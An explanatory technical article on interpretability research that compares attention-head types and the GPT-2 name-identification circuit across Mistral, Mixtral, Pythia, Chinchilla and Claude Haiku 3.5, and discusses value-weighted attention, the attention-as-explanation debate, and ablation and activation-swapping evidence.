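No published study seems to have traced GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences about Mary and John in Mistral or Mixtral. The closest full reproduction is in GPT-2 Medium, where *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found the main parts, including heads that detect the repeated name, inhibition heads and mover heads. It also found one active negative mover, head 19.1, which is 79% of the way through the model's 24 layers. This is close to the positions of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, at 83% and 92%. The paper argues that part of the circuit is a general method for choosing one item from a list, which makes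 it more plausible that other models have something similar.

Venkatesh tested the task in Pythia and Qwen2.5, but only by removing heads, which doesn't show what role each head plays. In the three Pythia models, from smallest to largest, the most important head is in layers 8, 12 and 16. These layers are 67%, 50% and 50% of the way through the models, so the head doesn't get relatively deeper as the models grow.

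The models in that study also gave the correct name only a slightly higher score than the other name. The difference was 0.29 to 0.55 in Pythia and 0.39 to 1.37 in Qwen, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small on Wang and colleagues' sentences. The two studies used different sentences, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a circuit is hard to identify when the behaviour is this weak.

There is better evidence for the part of the circuit that copies names. MAPS recovered the name movers and negative name movers of GPT-2 small and found 25 more heads there that perform similar operations. It also identified heads that copy names in Pythia 12B. Removing these heads lowered accuracy on a name-copying task from 100% to 24%, while removing random heads had no effect. Name-copying heads therefore exist outside GPT-2, but it isn't known whether other models connect them to inhibition heads in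 the same way.

### The evidence for each head type

In this table, "inferred" means researchers have found that type of head in a similar model but not in the one named. For Mixtral, the similar model is often Mistral.

| Head type | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | Sense of generalising that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attention sink | measured | measured | measured | kind; the share of heads differs between GPT-2 XL and Mistral |
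| Previous-token | measured | measured on prose, without a standard score | inferred from Mistral | kind |
| Duplicate-token | measured | measured on prose, without a standard score | inferred from Mistral | kind |
| Induction | measured | measured by removal; published scores doubtful | inferred from Mistral | kind; proportion and relative depth only tentatively, from Llama |
| Retrieval | untested | measured | measured | kind and rough proportion across four newer families; place only between Mistral and Mixtral |
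| Successor | measured | inferred from Pythia | inferred from Pythia | kind, outside the Mistral pair |
| Name-copying | measured | inferred from Pythia | inferred from Pythia | kind, outside the Mistral pair |
| Suppression of related tokens | measured | inferred from Llama and Pythia | inferred from Llama and Pythia | kind, outside the Mistral pair |
| Factual relations, such as country to capital | measured in XL | inferred from Llama and Pythia | inferred from Llama and Pythia | kind, outside the Mistral pair |
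| Function-vector | measured | inferred from Llama 2, where scores are low | inferred from Llama 2 | kind, weakly |
| Complete name circuit | measured in small and Medium | untested | untested | kind, within GPT-2 only |

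## Does a similar pattern mean a similar function?

A similar attention pattern is only weak evidence of a similar function. In GPT-2 small, name movers and negative name movers both attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary", but name movers raise the score for "Mary" while negative name movers lower it. To show that a head in GPT-2 and a head in Mistral have the same function, a researcher also needs to know what each head outputs and whether the rest of the model uses it.

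### Weight times value

A head's output for token i is the weighted sum

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(xⱼ) is token j's vector after it has passed through the OV circuit. The size of each term depends on the length of f(xⱼ), which the map doesn't show, as well as on the weight. Here is an invented row for "sat" in which the two can't be confused:

| Token | Weight | Transformed value | Length of that vector | Weight × length |
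|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.9 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| cat | 0.1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.50 |

BOS gets nine times as much attention as "cat", yet "cat" contributes more than five times as much to the output.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this effect in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Many of BERT's heads attend strongly to a marker that separates two passages. The more attention this marker got, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), so the heads took little from it despite the large weights. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although they got about as much attention. An attention map can therefore overstate the influence of words such as "the".

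The product of weight and length is called value-weighted attention. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, used it to study how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They first found the 32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers that add most to the right letter's score. They then sorted the heads by their value-weighted maps at the last token:

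- **Correct-letter heads** attend to the letter of the right answer.
- **Uniform heads** attend about equally to all four letters.
- **Single-letter heads** mostly attend to one particular letter, whichever answer is right.
- **Amplification heads** attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen information that is already there.

Lieberum and colleagues used the length of the value vector before the output matrix, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues used its length after. The length after the output matrix is the better choice for Mistral. Four query heads share each value vector, so the length before the output matrix is the same for all four, even if one head's output matrix shrinks the vector to almost nothing. The earlier length is also partly arbitrary, because doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix doubles that length without changing the head's output.

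### Direction matters too

Value-weighted attention still ignores the direction of each vector. Suppose a head gives "cat" a weight of 0.75 and "sat" a weight of 0.25, and that their transformed values are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The weighted vectors are (1.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), which sum to an output of (1, 0). The contribution from "sat" cancels a third of the contribution from "cat".

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction by measuring how far each term points the same way as the total output oᵢ:

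cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × (length of f(xⱼ) / length of oᵢ) × cos(angle between f(xⱼ) and oᵢ)

These contributions sum to 1 but can be negative. In the example, they are 1.5 for "cat" and −0.5 for "sat".

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared the measures by ranking tokens with each one, setting the transformed values of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recording how much worse the model predicted the text. A good measure should identify the tokens whose removal harms the predictions most. In Mistral 7B and three other models, plain attention weights performed worst, value-weighted attention did better, and contribution weights did best. The main tests left sink tokens in place, so removing sinks doesn't explain the differences.

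Adding direction improved the ranking more than adding length did. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in contributions from tokens after the first. Weight and length explained 58%, and weight and direction explained 83%. Length probably has a small effect because the value vectors within a head, apart from the first token's, are all of similar length (*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, 2026).

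Value weighting therefore mainly corrects for attention sinks. This is convenient for Mistral, where the sink can be BOS or a full stop, because researchers don't have to decide which column to delete.

The sink's own value vector does have some effect, however. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama it points slightly against those of other tokens, and that shrinking it made the model's predictions worse. They conclude that sinks actively suppress information. This is compatible with the view that sinks let a head do nothing, since a head with many small leftover weights needs something to cancel their contribution.

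### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before most of this work on individual heads, researchers argued about what attention weights can explain. The dispute was about an older design, in which a network that reads a text word by word in both directions is followed by a single attention layer and a classifier.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction. They found that neither was generally true. On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the effect of deleting each word. Shuffling the attention weights often made little difference to the prediction. They also found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. For one negative review, the model attended mainly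 to "waste", but its prediction was just as negative when they moved the attention to "was".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these altered weights didn't come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, which made it easy to find some that worked. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

1. **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to attend equally to every word. On two news tasks, these did almost as well as normal models, so attention wasn't needed there and the tasks couldn't settle the question.
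2. **Different random seeds.** They retrained the normal model to see how much attention varies by chance. On one medical task it varied a lot, which made the altered weights look less remarkable.
3. **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, but the attention usually couldn't differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search.
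4. **Weights as a guide.** They gave the weights to a simpler model that looks at each word without its context. If the weights identify important words, they should help.

The table shows the results of the last test as F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
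| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Normal attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The normal model's weights were more useful than the adversary's on three of the four tasks, so they hold information about which words matter. But the adversary's existence supports Jain and Wallace's warning that a map needn't be the only possible account of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which describes what the model does. The task also matters. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but couldn't get them to produce different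 attention.

Later work asked what a particular head does, rather than whether attention explains a prediction, and tested the answer by intervening in the model. Wang and colleagues found that the more a GPT-2 name mover attended to a name, the more its output favoured that name, with a correlation above 0.81. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of the OV circuit and found the attended name among the top five outputs 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Attention is therefore a good guide to how strongly these heads act, but only once one knows whether they make the attended name more or less likely.

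Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write that researchers have come to use attention maps to form hypotheses and interventions to test them. That seems right, although their survey isn't reliable on every detail. It describes GPT-2's head 9.9 as suppressing the correct name, but Wang and colleagues found that the head promotes it.

Jain and Wallace suspected that attention was misleading because each word's vector already contained information from the words around it. In a simpler network that didn't mix information between words before the attention layer, the correlation between attention and another measure of importance rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews. Their concern still applies to GPT-2 and Mistral, because every transformer layer after the first receives vectors that have been mixed in this way.

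### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study several heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They chose heads that illustrate particular problems, so these cases show how reading attention maps can go wrong but not how often it does.

Earlier research found a head in an early layer of Haiku that helps measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a wider range of texts, it also joins the parts of split words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret", and the parts of years. Haiku's tokenizer splits years after the first digit, so in 1776 the head attends from "776" to "1". The three functions form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. If a researcher compared this head with one in another model using only history texts, both might look like simple year heads. The rule for years isn't obvious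 from the attention maps either. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

One attention head matches rhymes. At "gleam" in a poem, it attends to the line break after "dream". It behaves like an induction head, except that "gleam" hasn't appeared before. Feature attributions show that the query contains a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, which matches a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. A test on repeated random tokens measures only exact matches, so it could give this head a low score.

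Researchers first noticed one attention head because it picks the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activate it most are multiple-choice questions. It seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as the name of the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think it probably has one general function, but they aren't sure. The correct-letter heads described by Lieberum and colleagues may also do more than their name suggests, since that study covered only multiple-choice questions.

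One attention head picks out the item that doesn't belong in a list. In a sentence that lists Zambia among European countries, it attends from "Europe" to "Zambia". Luger and colleagues tested the head on 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, when one of the five is foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. It does this because its weights make a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) but leave it nearly orthogonal to the keys of foreign cities (0.01).

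This is strong evidence that the head can find an odd item, but its maps on ordinary text are still hard to read, even for someone who knows what to look for. Some of its strongest examples aren't about places, and others link places that all belong together.

### Why "Ivory" attended to "a"

One of those confusing examples comes from a text about a trip to Zambia. The odd-one-out head gave 0.87 of the attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Luger and colleagues traced this to two heads:

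1. Earlier in the text is "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity.
2. A head in an earlier layer attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes features for Zambia into the residual stream at "a".
3. The odd-one-out head compares "Ivory" with what is now stored at "a". Ivory Coast doesn't fit with Zambia, so it attends there.

Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" to 0.08, as one would expect if the head detects mismatches. With the Zambian capital, Lusaka, it fell to 0.10. Across the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the attention.

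The word "a" is unrelated to Zambia, and the later head's map doesn't suggest any connection. Maps of middle layers are harder to read than those of early layers partly because earlier heads have had more chances to move information onto unrelated tokens. Value weighting doesn't help, since it shows how much a head takes from a position but not where the information came from.

So different attention maps don't prove different functions either. Suppose a head in Mistral made the same comparison, but an earlier Mistral head had stored the information about Zambia at a comma. The later head would then attend to different tokens from its counterpart.

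### A ladder of evidence

The evidence that two heads do the same job can be arranged as a ladder, from the easiest to obtain to the most convincing:

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similar attention maps | that the heads attend to different positions on these texts | what they write |
| Similar value-weighted maps | that they look alike only because both attend to a sink | whether one raises a score that the other lowers |
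| Similar QK and OV weights | opposite effects, and a coincidence limited to the chosen texts | whether the model uses the output |
| Same effect when removed | that either head makes no difference to the task | whether removal causes general damage; whether other heads compensate |
| Same effect when activations are swapped between prompts | that the effect is only general damage | what the heads do on other tasks |

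A pair of heads can pass a higher test and fail a lower one, as the two imaginary Zambia heads would. A pair that passes all five tests is the most convincing case.

A researcher can compare Mistral's weight matrices directly with Mixtral's, but not with GPT-2's, because the residual streams of GPT-2 and Mistral differ in width and their dimensions have no common meaning. The practical alternative is to compare what the circuits do to words, for example whether both turn "France" into "Paris". This is harder for QK circuits, especially with Mistral's rotary position embeddings.

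The simplest way to remove a head is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's average output, so they replaced outputs with averages instead. Comparing Mistral with GPT-2 requires removing a single query head in Mistral rather than a whole KV group. The experiments that masked Mistral's retrieval heads also tested the effect of removing heads, but they have no counterpart in GPT-2.

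**Swapping.** Lieberum and colleagues ran Chinchilla on one question, but replaced the outputs of the 45 heads and feed-forward layers they were studying with outputs from another question that had a different right answer. Chinchilla then mostly chose the letter that was right for the other question. This is more informative than removal, because a damaged model might make any mistake, whereas Chinchilla changed its answer in the specific way expected from the inserted outputs. The same method could be used to compare GPT-2 and Mistral despite their different widths, because each swap takes place within one model. However, both models need to be able to do the task. Multiple-choice questions wouldn't work for GPT-2, since even the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored only 26% when choosing a letter, about the same as guessing.

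An explanation of what a head does may hold on one kind of text and fail on another, even when it is tested with swaps. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the queries and keys of Chinchilla's correct-letter heads to three dimensions, which worked as well as the full vectors when answers were labelled A to D. With random capital letters as labels, the same three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads didn't seem to help at all, although Chinchilla was also poor at that version of the task.

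### How backup heads mislead

Removing an important head can make it look unimportant if other heads take over its function. Suppose a head in GPT-2 and a head in Mistral each add 2.0 to the correct name's lead over the wrong one. When a researcher removes the GPT-2 head, a backup head becomes active and adds 1.7, so the lead falls by only 0.3. If Mistral has no backup, its lead falls by the full 2.0. The two heads perform the same function but appear to differ greatly in importance. Removing only the backup head also changes little, so a researcher may conclude that it does nothing.

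It helps to measure a head's direct effect as well as its total effect. The direct effect is what the head adds to the final scores without passing through later heads. In the example, both heads have a direct effect of 2.0, so the low total effect in GPT-2 is a sign that something compensates. Removing a head together with its suspected backups is another check.

The two measures can differ for other reasons too. In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which Lieberum and colleagues couldn't fully explain. Head 18 in layer 24 adds little to the scores directly but has a very large total effect, because it passes information about the right answer to the correct-letter heads. A search based only on direct effects would underrate it. Swapping activations doesn't avoid these problems, since a swap can also trigger compensation.

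### Is a single head the right unit?

All five tests compare one head with another, but a function may be spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained networks to imitate the attention layers of an 18-layer model using a large set of simple features. When each feature could use only one head's attention pattern, the networks usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They describe these results as preliminary.

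Luger and colleagues also suspect that some functions are spread over several heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. If this is common, a GPT-2 head might have no single counterpart in Mistral even though a group of Mistral heads performs the same function. Swapping the outputs of groups of heads could detect this, but matching individual maps would miss it.
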